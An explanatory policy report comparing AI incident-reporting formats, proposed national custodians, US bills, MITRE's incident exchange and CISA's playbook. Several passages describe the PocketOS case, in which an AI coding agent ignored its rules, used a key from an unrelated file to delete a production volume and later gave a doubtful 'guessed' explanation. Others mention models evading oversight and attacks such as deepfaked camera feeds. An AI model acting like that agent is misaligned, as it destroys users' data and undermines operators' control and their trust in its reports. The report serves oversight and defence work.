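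The format also has no field for the instructions an AI system was given. According to Crane, the agent's rules barred it from running destructive commands unless the user asked. The format has a checkbox for people using an AI system in an unintended or wrongful way, but none for a system acting without instruction, which is the basis of the US agencies' definition of a control incident.

Finally, the format has no separate field for logs of the agent's actions. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane published this explanation, but it is weak evidence because a language model can give a plausible account of its behaviour that does not match the actual cause. A log would at least show which files the agent opened and which commands it sent.

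A submitter could put all of this in the description or attach it as supporting material. But without a dedicated field to search, a custodian with hundreds of such reports would have to read each one to find the cases where an agent used a key it had found by chance. Perset and colleagues might answer that they designed the format for policymakers, who mostly need to know which systems cause which harms. They also suggest that authorities may want extra guidelines for obtaining information about causes from people with privileged access. Authorities would need such guidelines for agents almost from the start.

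### CSET's components for mandatory reporting

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose nine components for the mandatory part of a hybrid scheme they outlined in 2024. They compared AI incident databases and related documents with reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. Frase also contributed to the OECD's paper, and the two formats overlap. Dixon and Frase adopt the OECD's definition of an incident and its seven types of harm.

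Unlike the OECD, they separate near misses from other hazards. They want companies to report near misses but generally leave other hazards to voluntary reporting.

Their format also covers severity in more detail. Instead of choosing one of the OECD's levels, a reporter would describe how badly the incident affected people, how many it reached, how long and how often they experienced the harm, and whether it fell disproportionately on one group. The reporter would also note whether the harm was reversible and whether those affected could challenge or opt out of the system's output. Dixon and Frase do not explain how to combine these factors into a score, so two custodians could still rank the same incident differently.

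The technical component consists of standard documents. A system card or model card describes what an AI system is for, how it works and how its developer tested it, and a datasheet describes the training data. Dixon and Frase found that existing databases contain few of these details because developers often do not publish them. Another field covers the safeguards and policies in place before the incident.

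For PocketOS, that field would record the rule against destructive commands and the lack of a confirmation step. The cards would add less, because a model card for Claude Opus 4.6 would be much the same for every incident involving the model and would not show what the agent did with the token. PocketOS also could not supply a datasheet, because Anthropic trained the model.

Dixon and Frase accept that reporters will not know everything at first. They recommend that an independent agency investigate significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport accidents in the United States. Such an agency could ask Cursor and Railway for their logs. CSET calls the components "intentionally high level", and regulators in each sector would have to write the actual questions.

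### FLARE-AI

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that people who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell. The paper compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while one from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even though an attack on one model may work on others.

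Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce and fix the problem. The FLARE-AI form is meant to satisfy both by showing only the questions that apply, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. It accepts incidents as well as flaws, because Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" for both.

A report begins with three yes-or-no questions:

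- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the software stops the ordinary report and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine the next questions. The reporter identifies the AI system, describes the problem and its effects, and can add evidence, steps to reproduce the problem and any plans to publish. An early version required contact details, but Longpre and colleagues made them optional after hearing that the requirement would deter anonymous reports.

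The software then writes the answers in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information using a shared vocabulary. In a sample report, someone has extracted part of the weights of several OpenAI models by sending them ordinary queries. The file has labeled entries for the affected system (GPT-3.5-Turbo), the severity (high), and the reporter's plan (to publish within 30 days). The labels let a recipient's computer read the report without anyone retyping it and link it to other reports about the same model.

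FLARE-AI uses the same labels to route reports. When a reporter selects a model, the software proposes the model's developer as a recipient. It may also propose a security coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and an incident database if harm has occurred. The reporter chooses among these recipients, and the software sends each one the report in the format it uses. In the full design, developers receive all the technical details and incident databases receive only public information. Reporters can also download the file without sending it to anyone. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports on a server.

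The public demonstration does only part of this. Users can complete the form, download a report and generate a list of recipients, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). When the tool launched on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but nobody has measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

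FLARE-AI would handle some of the PocketOS details better than the other formats. It has optional fields for how the user accessed the model and for a session identifier, which a developer can use to find the logs. But its routing would probably have missed the most useful recipient, Railway, the hosting company that changed how deletions work. Selecting Claude would send the report to Anthropic, and a hosting company doesn't clearly fit any group on FLARE-AI's list of AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases.

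| | OECD | CSET | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Incidents and hazards, including near misses | Incidents and near misses | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities |
| Size | 29 criteria, 7 mandatory | 9 components, each with several elements | Up to 30 fields, 6 required |
| Reporter's identity | Mandatory | Depends on the scheme | Contact details optional |
| Type of harm | Seven types | The same seven | Broad types with subcategories |
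| Severity | Five levels | Seven factors, no overall score | Separate ratings for individuals and society |
| Cause | Six possible links to the AI system | Technical and other factors | Factors compatible with a standard list of software weaknesses |
| AI system | Name and version, optional | System or model card and datasheet | System required; version and means of access |
| Existing safeguards | No separate field | Included | No separate field in the published example |
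| Steps to reproduce | Optional | No separate field | Optional |
| Plans to publish | No separate field | No separate field | Optional |

### A format is not a reporting system

The OECD's format standardises what people report, but it does not designate a custodian for confidential reports or protect reporters from employers or regulators. Of the seven dimensions Wei and Heim use to describe a reporting system, it mainly settles which events count and how far the risk materialised. Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to submit a report, and leave most of the other choices to whoever adopts the format.

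The engineer who found the failed command in the hospital example could describe it on the OECD's form. But she would have to give her email address and affiliation without any promise about who would see them. Perset and colleagues propose only one destination for reports, the OECD's incidents monitor, which is a public website.

Dixon and Frase intend their format for an independent body outside the companies. FLARE-AI has no custodian by default, and each recipient handles the reports it receives under its own rules. Longpre and colleagues present FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not for meeting legal reporting duties, and write that researchers still need safe harbours.

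The OECD runs two other projects that people could confuse with the format. One is its incidents monitor, which relies on news articles. The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly, according to its *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. However, Longpre and colleagues found no public submission form, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) still analysed only media reports.

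The other project is the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that companies use the framework to describe how they manage AI risks, so that others can see how they apply the G7's code of conduct. The news site IT-Online reports that the OECD has since launched a simpler second version to attract smaller businesses. The framework's reports cover company practices, not particular incidents.

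### Who uses the OECD's criteria

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have adopted the 29 criteria as its official reporting form. The clearest sign of use comes from Longpre and colleagues, who write that some countries, including the Netherlands, use the format to share information internally. They do not say which Dutch bodies take part or how many reports those bodies exchange. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Dutch data protection authority was still worried about a lack of progress on "the visibility of incidents".

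The EU has moved towards the OECD format without adopting it. In draft guidance on reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible", but it published its own reporting template alongside the guidance. Companies would therefore use the EU's form and its legal definition of a serious incident, even where the questions resemble the OECD's.

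Perset and colleagues urged countries to agree on a format before setting up their reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be "costly and inefficient". California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws focused on critical safety incidents, and US agencies have defined control incidents. Any of these authorities could still use the OECD's questions, but would first have to match its own categories to the OECD's.

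## Think-tank designs for a national reporting body

The common formats specify what a report should contain but not who should receive it. Between 2023 and 2025, several researchers and think tanks proposed national schemes for collecting AI incident reports, and members of the US Congress put related ideas into bills. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of them. The researchers and think tanks agree that databases built from news stories miss too much, but they differ over whether companies should have to report and who should hold the reports.

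### From near misses to a hybrid scheme

Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, published the oldest of these proposals in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2023. Organisations that design, develop and deploy AI systems would report near misses and share what they learned through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive scheme like aviation's. Wei and Heim class this as a system for learning and contrast it with another proposal, in which citizens' reports could lead a regulator to audit a company.

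Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, worried more about what a voluntary scheme would miss. They compared incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which left out incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. In transport, investigative boards had found the causes of accidents, and regulators had based safety rules on their findings. In cybersecurity, the US government was replacing voluntary standards with mandates. Dixon and Frase concluded that an AI scheme should combine three kinds of reporting:

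- Mandatory reporting, in which organisations must promptly report certain incidents.
- Voluntary reporting, in which organisations and individuals can report what the mandate leaves out.
- Citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report harm they have suffered or noticed.

They also argue that including a voluntary option may make companies less resistant to a mandate.

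In Dixon and Frase's proposal, the custodian can be any "independent external organization", such as a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. There could be several custodians, because Dixon and Frase want one national authority to set minimum requirements that agencies and other groups then adapt to their own sectors. Their proposal is therefore more a set of rules for reporting bodies than a plan for a single one. They leave which incidents companies must report and how custodians would share the data to later work.

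Dixon and Frase are more definite about the separate agency that would investigate significant incidents. AI companies would have to build their systems so that the agency's investigators could collect evidence. They suggest something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which could save a snapshot of a model's technical data and surroundings during an incident. In the PocketOS case, such a recorder might have shown why the agent used a key from an unrelated file, or at least which files it had opened first. Dixon and Frase expect companies to worry that recorders would expose trade secrets or create security risks.

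### A voluntary hub at NIST

Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) set out the most detailed American design in *Message Incoming*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2024. They asked Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub that would accept reports from companies, researchers, civil society groups, whistleblowers and the public. The hub would use the OECD's definitions of an incident and a hazard, so a laboratory could also report discovering that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon.

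The form would allow detailed reports but require as little information as possible, because companies fear leaks and dislike paperwork. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The public would see some of the data, in less detail, and only government agencies would see sensitive specifications of AI systems. Companies that contributed could get earlier or fuller access to other reports. A company that refused to share its own reports with other contributors, even in redacted form, would lose that access.

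Croxton and colleagues chose NIST as the likely custodian. It sets technical standards with companies but does not enforce laws against them, and it already runs the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of software weaknesses. They compared its position to NASA's in aviation. Their second choice was CISA, which manages several reporting systems, but they saw no reason to believe it had expertise in algorithmic discrimination or in chemical and biological threats.

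The hub's staff could follow up on credible threats and share reports with the leaders of the Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense departments. The staff might also share reports with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although both enforce the law. Croxton and colleagues write that the staff should take steps "to minimize retribution" against organisations that report voluntarily, but do not describe the steps.

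They estimate that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. They take the lower figure from the initial funding of NIST's AI Safety Institute and base the upper one on the $73.9 million 2024 budget of a mandatory federal programme for reporting cyberattacks. Presumably they scaled that budget down because a voluntary hub would not need to write and enforce regulations, but they do not show the calculation.

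David Robusto, one of the memo's four authors, proposed the hub again in January 2025 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* no longer mentions CISA as a possible home. It puts more weight on legislation, because a law could guarantee that the hub would last and keep its reports confidential and secure. Robusto also expects reports from people harmed by AI, and gives the example of a company whose tenant-screening software allegedly discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. The company agreed to pay more than $2 million. Both memos call for laws to stop employers from retaliating against staff who report to the hub.

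### The British proposal

In the UK, existing regulators each oversee AI in their own sector. *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper by Shaffer Shane for the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, argued that this would leave gaps. Some regulators would collect reports, but probably not about new kinds of harm from the most advanced models. The government could then learn of such harm from the news.

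The proposed custodian is a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Shaffer Shane recommends three steps:

1. Government bodies report incidents in their own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits. The government could do this by extending its existing standard for publishing information about the algorithms it uses.
2. DSIT asks regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are.
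3. DSIT builds the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. This would begin with the most urgent gap and might eventually hold reports from every UK regulator.

The first step doesn't require persuading companies to report, because a government can tell its own departments to do so. Secrecy is also less necessary, and Shaffer Shane suggests that the government might publish these reports. But the proposal doesn't start with reports from frontier developers, whose models are a large part of the reason for it. According to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre later published a report, in September 2025, on how well prepared the UK was for AI-related security incidents.

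### Bills in Congress

Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure AI Act in May 2024, a few weeks before the first hub memo. The bill would have created a voluntary database of AI security and safety incidents, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2024). *Sens. Warner, Tillis offer bill to bolster tracking of AI-powered cybersecurity incidents* (Inside Cybersecurity, 2024) reported that the database would have been open to the public and included near misses. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

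Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced a smaller bill in September 2024, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). It would have required NIST to study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed and, if Congress provided the money, to add AI weaknesses to the National Vulnerability Database. The House science committee approved the bill five days after its introduction, but it went no further and lapsed too. A section with almost the same heading appeared in April 2026 in a much longer bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

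Ross introduced a new version in June 2026. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the text the committee adopted, would have NIST run a programme for the voluntary reporting of AI flaws, with a national database that NIST could keep itself or assign to a university or research institution. The bill defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that let someone or something violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone is harmed or means harm.

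The bill does much less about incidents. NIST would bring interested groups together to consider whether tracking incidents is useful and worth the cost, and would report to Congress within three years. NIST would also support the development of non-binding "norms" for disclosure. The bill has no confidentiality clause or safe harbour. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, hoped the full House would take it up before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If Congress does not pass the bill by then, it will lapse like the others.

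A week after Ross introduced her bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a mandatory scheme, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky would have seven days to report to the department events such as a model's attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, attempted theft of its weights, and the discovery that it has dangerous capabilities. The department could issue subpoenas and fine a developer up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate offence. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

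Moran's bill defines a near miss in an unusual way, as a serious event that was likely to happen and that only luck prevented. Developers would have to report these events, but not ones that their own safeguards stopped. This would limit the number of reports and select the cases in which no safeguard worked. The expired password in the hospital example is luck of this kind, but the bill would cover that event only if it involved a designated model and a serious risk to national security or public safety.

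*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also favours a legal mandate. It compares frontier AI development with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-sciences research, and would use reports to counter threats to national security. Such a regime would rely less on voluntary, confidential disclosures than Shrishak's, because the law would require developers to report.

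The table sets the think-tank designs beside the two reporting bills of June 2026.

| Design | Custodian | Who reports | What they report | Confidentiality | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrishak | On aviation's model | Designers, developers and deployers, voluntarily | Near misses | Confidential | Learning, without punishment |
| Dixon and Frase | One or more independent bodies | Organisations, partly by law; anyone else voluntarily | Incidents | Left to later work | Investigation by a separate agency |
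| Croxton and colleagues | NIST, or possibly CISA, for $10–25 million a year | Anyone, voluntarily | OECD incidents and hazards | Reporters can show their names only to staff; only government sees sensitive system details | Follow-up; sharing with other agencies, including enforcers |
| Robusto | NIST | Anyone, voluntarily | OECD incidents and hazards | As above, with guarantees in law | Analysis, standards and guidance |
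| Shaffer Shane | DSIT | UK government bodies first | Failures of public-sector AI first | Government might publish public-sector reports | Investigation and response |
| Ross's bill | NIST, a university or a research institution | Anyone, voluntarily | Flaws; incidents only under study | None specified | Tracking and guidance |
| Moran's bill | Commerce Department | Developers of designated models, by law | Specified behaviour, thefts, capabilities and near misses | Exempt from public-records laws | Response to the risk; penalties for not reporting |

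### Who could hold the reports

A regulator is the usual custodian when companies must report. Wei and Heim cite evidence that product safety improves when the public can report to regulators, especially if the regulators can act on what they learn. They also cite a study of laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, which found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average. But a regulator may not want many reports, because a long list of failures can make it look bad. The United States also has no single AI regulator.

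An independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) would suit a small number of serious incidents, but fully investigating thousands of near misses would cost far too much. The NTSB has no power to regulate, and it lets companies and outside experts take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim write that companies are more willing to join because they gain access to information about the accident.

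A reporting body at a university or non-profit would be cheaper to set up and less exposed to politics. A non-profit already oversees the AI Incident Database, but the database's main contributors come from civil society, not from the companies that know most about incidents. Heather Frase and Dixon called citizen reporting "invaluable, but insufficient" while Frase was on that non-profit's board. Croxton and colleagues add that such a database lasts only as long as its organisation supports it.

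Wei and Heim describe an American database of dam incidents that draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. In cybersecurity, a laboratory run by the non-profit MITRE maintains the main list of known software vulnerabilities with funding from CISA. A non-profit could probably maintain a similar database of AI incidents if it had steady public funding and legal protection for its reports. Ross's bill would allow a university or research institution to keep the database, but would not legally protect the reports.

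The members of an industry body understand the reports and can change their own models. Several frontier developers have already agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how the agreement is used were unclear. A company may also hesitate to describe its failures to a group of competitors, and a forum of companies is an awkward place for an employee to report her employer.

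Some designs send reports to more than one recipient. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) favours sending safety information to trusted recipients in both government and industry. Each recipient can then receive only what it needs, but there are more places from which a report can leak.

### Separating the custodian from the regulator

Both hub memos favour NIST partly because it does not regulate. Their reasoning, together with Wei and Heim's, amounts to an argument with four premises:

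1. Much of what is worth knowing about near misses and flaws is known only to people who may be at fault, or whose employers may be.
2. These people report less if they expect someone to use the report against them.
3. A regulator cannot convincingly promise not to use what it reads.
4. A body that has no power to punish can make that promise.

If all four are true, voluntary reports meant for learning should go to a body that does not regulate.

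The first premise fits events inside a company, like the failed command in the hospital example, but not the case of a tenant whom a screening program has wrongly rejected. She has done nothing wrong, and she probably wants someone with the power to act on her complaint. A hub at NIST would receive her report and the engineer's through the same channel, but NIST's lack of enforcement power, which reassures the engineer, is a drawback for her.

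People like the tenant might rarely report to a national body anyway. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product went to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% went to a government agency.

The second premise is well supported. Wei and Heim find that fear of being identified and punished is one of the main reasons individuals do not report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. But regulators are only one source of this fear. An employee may lose her job, and a company may lose a lawsuit or a customer. Sending reports to NIST instead of a regulator does not remove these risks, so both memos add protection against retaliation.

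Aviation offers evidence both for and against the third premise. Pilots' distrust of the FAA led to ASRS, yet the FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, some of them with labour unions. People will sometimes confide in an agency that can punish them if someone they trust helps run the programme, but AI companies have almost no unions that could do this.

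Congress could also try to make a regulator's promise credible by writing it into law, as Moran's bill would. The bill would bar courts and agencies from using a report against the developer that filed it, and bar every level of government from using the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still respond to a danger and punish a failure to report. The developer would remain liable for the incident if someone could prove the case with information obtained independently.

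That last exception might worry a cautious company. Officials who have read a report know what happened and where to look for other evidence, and it could be hard to show afterwards that they found it independently. ASRS largely avoids this problem because NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, does not tell the FAA which pilot reported.

The hub's design is weakest here, and the fourth premise depends on it. Suppose the engineer reports the failed command and gives her name only to the hub's staff. If they send the report to the FTC with the supplier's name in it, the FTC can investigate her employer, so NIST's lack of enforcement powers has not helped her much. The hub would need a rule that staff remove company names before sharing a voluntary report with an enforcement agency, or a law that stops the agency from acting on the report. There could be exceptions for crimes and serious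 harm, as in aviation.

NIST's neutrality may not last either. It is part of the Commerce Department, which would gain powers to fine AI developers under Moran's bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have gone further, having developers report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is inside NIST, and undergo audits by organisations the center licensed. The memos recommended NIST in 2024 and early 2025 because it had no regulatory role. If Congress gives it one, the same reasoning would favour a different custodian.

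The argument still supports a separate custodian for voluntary reports by people inside companies, if the custodian controls what reaches the regulator. But it gives no reason to keep mandatory notices of serious harm from a regulator, or to send the tenant's complaint to a body that cannot help her.

### What a weak custodian lacks

A custodian that cannot punish anyone may also be unable to get much done. Few companies joined the railway copy of ASRS, for example, and despite NASA's neutrality, some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective, according to Wei and Heim.

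Experience in medicine also casts doubt on voluntary reporting. Croxton and colleagues name the Food and Drug Administration's reporting system as one of the models for their voluntary hub. Yet by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, 90% of the reports in the agency's central database come from medical device manufacturers that are legally required to report. If AI companies also reported mainly when required, a voluntary hub would receive reports from researchers and the public but few from developers.

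Croxton and colleagues reply that companies would report to build public trust, improve safety across the industry and earn "favor with enforcement agencies". The last benefit conflicts with confidentiality, since an agency can favour a company for reporting only if it knows who reported.

A reporting programme also needs money and expert staff, because an account of an agent's misbehaviour may run to thousands of lines of logs that only an experienced engineer can interpret. At the meeting where the House Science Committee approved Ross's bill, Obernolte offered and then withdrew two amendments to another bill. They would have raised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's authorised funding to $100 million and let it hire enough technical experts. Members of Congress withdraw amendments for many reasons, so this does not prove that the committee opposed the money, but it does show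 that unanimous support for a reporting programme does not guarantee a matching budget.

A weak custodian also cannot demand evidence. If the supplier in the hospital example refused to hand over the agent's logs, NIST would have to work from the engineer's description. Dixon and Frase's separate investigator could demand evidence about significant incidents if Congress gave it that power. The custodian would refer only those incidents to the investigator and keep the rest confidential, much as NASA passes on accidents but protects ordinary reports. Reporters would need to know in advance which incidents the custodian would refer.

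The remaining objection is that a new body would duplicate work that regulators already do. A developer might have to notify California about an incident and then describe it again to a federal hub. Other industries reduce this burden with a single point of contact. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes many kinds of reports, and forwards those about environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and those about railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. A similar system for AI would have to avoid forwarding confidential reports to regulators, perhaps by asking at the start whether the reporter is filing a legal notice or a voluntary report.

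Some duplication is useful. Wei and Heim note that in a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that someone else had also filed. An AI developer and the company its agent disrupted would also know different things about the same event. But each extra report would take more work than in aviation. A bird strike report is short and rarely embarrasses anyone, while a developer's lawyers may want to review every sentence about a model that escaped its limits.

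## MITRE's AI incident exchange and CISA's collaboration playbook

Two American organisations already accept confidential reports about the security of AI systems, although the national reporting bodies that think tanks proposed do not exist. MITRE opened an exchange for AI incidents in autumn 2024, and in January 2025 CISA published instructions for sharing AI security information with the agency. Security specialists designed both channels, mainly to help organisations defend AI systems against attackers. In July 2025 the US government announced a third channel, a centre for sharing information about AI threats, but nobody had reported its opening by early December 2026.

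### How MITRE's exchange works

MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing on 2 October 2024 as part of a wider project called Secure AI. The exchange belongs to MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre whose members fund its projects. MITRE (2024) named 16 collaborators on Secure AI, including Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, the security company CrowdStrike, and FS-ISAC, through which financial companies share information about threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, so the exchange began mostly with companies that use AI or sell security products.

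Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a "trusted community", whose members receive anonymised reports from others. The launch announcement does not guarantee admission or give criteria for it. In a slide presentation, Liaghati and Baker (2024) also invited companies to submit successful red-teaming exercises, in which an organisation's own testers attack its systems. An organisation can therefore contribute without disclosing a real breach.

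The reporting form concentrates on technical details. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, list the information that can help defenders most:

- the AI components affected, such as a model or dataset
- the affected system and its users
- the attacker
- how someone detected the incident

MITRE based the form on STIX, a standard format that security teams' software uses to exchange information about threats, so a recipient's software can read a report and compare it with others, much as it can with FLARE-AI's labelled files. Longpre and colleagues found 53 fields in a MITRE form, but Christina Liaghati, who leads MITRE's work on AI security, told IT Brew that MITRE had deliberately required few fields in the incident form to make sharing easier (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024).

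MITRE receives each report under a data sharing agreement and stores it in a protected database. It can then remove identifying details and pass the report to the trusted community. Liaghati said that anonymisation lets organisations share incidents without worrying about their reputations. The reports submitted to MITRE are confidential rather than anonymous, since MITRE needs to know which organisation is reporting to consider it for membership.

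MITRE does not explain in its announcements which details its staff remove, whether the submitter can check the result, or what members may do with a report. The data sharing agreement may cover these points. NASA's aviation system is easier to judge for someone worried about being identified, because NASA explains publicly how it removes a pilot's name.

The exchange also differs from NASA's system by rewarding the reporter's organisation, which receives data, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA gets personal protection from some penalties. An engineer who wanted to report a problem without her employer's knowledge would gain little from the exchange, and she presumably could not sign a data sharing agreement on the company's behalf.

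Colter and colleagues compare the exchange with two other services MITRE operates: the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities, and ASIAS, a database through which aviation organisations share safety information. ASIAS is the closer comparison because its contributors, like those to the AI exchange, give a third party information that they would not publish.

### The ATLAS catalogue

MITRE built the exchange around ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. It also contains countermeasures and case studies. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, an older catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks on ordinary computer systems.

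One case study began as a submission to ATLAS, according to MITRE (2023). It describes how two people in China stole $77 million through a local government's tax system, which used facial recognition to check users' identities. They bought photos of real people on the black market and turned them into crude videos of the people turning their heads, blinking, and opening and closing their mouths. They modified a cheap phone to send these videos to the recognition system instead of the phone's camera feed. This let them register accounts in other people's names and send invoices from a fake company.

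A case study like this breaks an attack into steps and matches each one to a technique in the catalogue. A bank that uses facial recognition can then test each step against its own system, for example by checking whether its app detects a fake camera feed. In September 2025 MITRE also began to grade the evidence for each technique, according to its *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Incident reports are particularly valuable for the last grade because laboratory tests cannot show what attackers are doing.

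### One report, from submission to use

MITRE has not published an account of how a report moves through the exchange, but a real attack can illustrate how the process should work. Ray is software for running AI programs across many computers. One of its interfaces accepted jobs without checking whether the sender had permission. Colter and colleagues write that security scans did not look for this weakness because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or an intended feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers used the weakness to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. By one estimate, the hijacked machines and computing time cost their users almost $1 billion.

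Suppose a bank noticed early on that its computing bill had jumped, and traced the extra jobs to an outsider. Its security team would fill in MITRE's form, naming Ray as the affected component, describing the system and the data stored on it, and explaining that the higher bill led them to discover the attack. The team wouldn't know who the attacker was, but it could describe the jobs they ran.

MITRE stores the report, removes the bank's name and anything else likely to identify it, and shares the rest with members of the trusted community. A hospital company that also uses Ray learns that someone is exploiting the interface, checks whether outsiders can reach its own machines, and blocks them if they can. It does not need to know which bank was attacked. If several members report similar thefts, MITRE can tell the community that the attack is spreading.

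MITRE might also write a public case study and add any new technique to ATLAS, so that organisations outside the community can protect themselves. The bank may be admitted to the community and start receiving other members' reports.

The example shows why exchanging incident reports can be useful even though lists of vulnerabilities already exist. Ray's users got little warning from their scanners while experts disputed whether the weakness counted as a vulnerability. A report that thieves were exploiting it would have given users a reason to act, whichever side was right.

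### CISA's playbook and the exercises behind it

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the playbook as guidance for organisations that provide, develop or adopt AI. The playbook explains how they can voluntarily share information with CISA and others through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA group in which government agencies and companies plan and coordinate cyber defence. It creates no new legal duties.

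CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an imaginary emergency. The first took place in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, where more than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through an attack on an AI system. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, hosted the second in San Francisco that September. Participants used a simulated incident at a financial company to test and improve a draft. About 150 specialists from US agencies, companies and foreign governments contributed to the playbook. They included staff from OpenAI and other AI developers, which gave CISA closer contact with developers than MITRE had through its list of collaborators.

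The playbook covers two situations. In the first, a company has noticed something that others may want to know about, such as suspicious attempts to reach a model, but has no incident to report. In the second, it has found an incident or a vulnerability. For these cases CISA provides a checklist, which covers much the same ground as MITRE's form:

- what happened, when, and how the company noticed
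- which AI systems, models or data are affected, and who uses them
- technical evidence, such as the internet addresses an attacker used
- what is known about the attacker and their methods
- what the company has done to limit the damage

The company doesn't have to complete the checklist before contacting CISA. CISA prefers an early report, even with gaps, because a warning is of little use once the attack has spread. JCDC members can write to the collaborative directly, and other organisations can use CISA's general reporting channels.

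CISA's analysts then check the information and combine it with what they know from other sources. Depending on what they find, they may warn other likely victims, circulate technical signs of the attack for companies to search for, work with the affected supplier on a fix, or publish an advisory. CISA can do some of this better than MITRE because, as a government agency, it can compare a report with intelligence from other agencies, and it already helps victims of ordinary cyberattacks. But its government status might also deter companies that worry about regulators from reporting.

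In the Ray example, CISA could therefore have helped the bank remove the attacker and warned other users. MITRE's exchange would mainly have provided the warning.

### How the traffic light labels work

An organisation that sends information to CISA chooses a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label to specify how widely the information may be shared. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the labels, which are used worldwide.

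| Label | Whom a recipient may pass the information to |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Others in the recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

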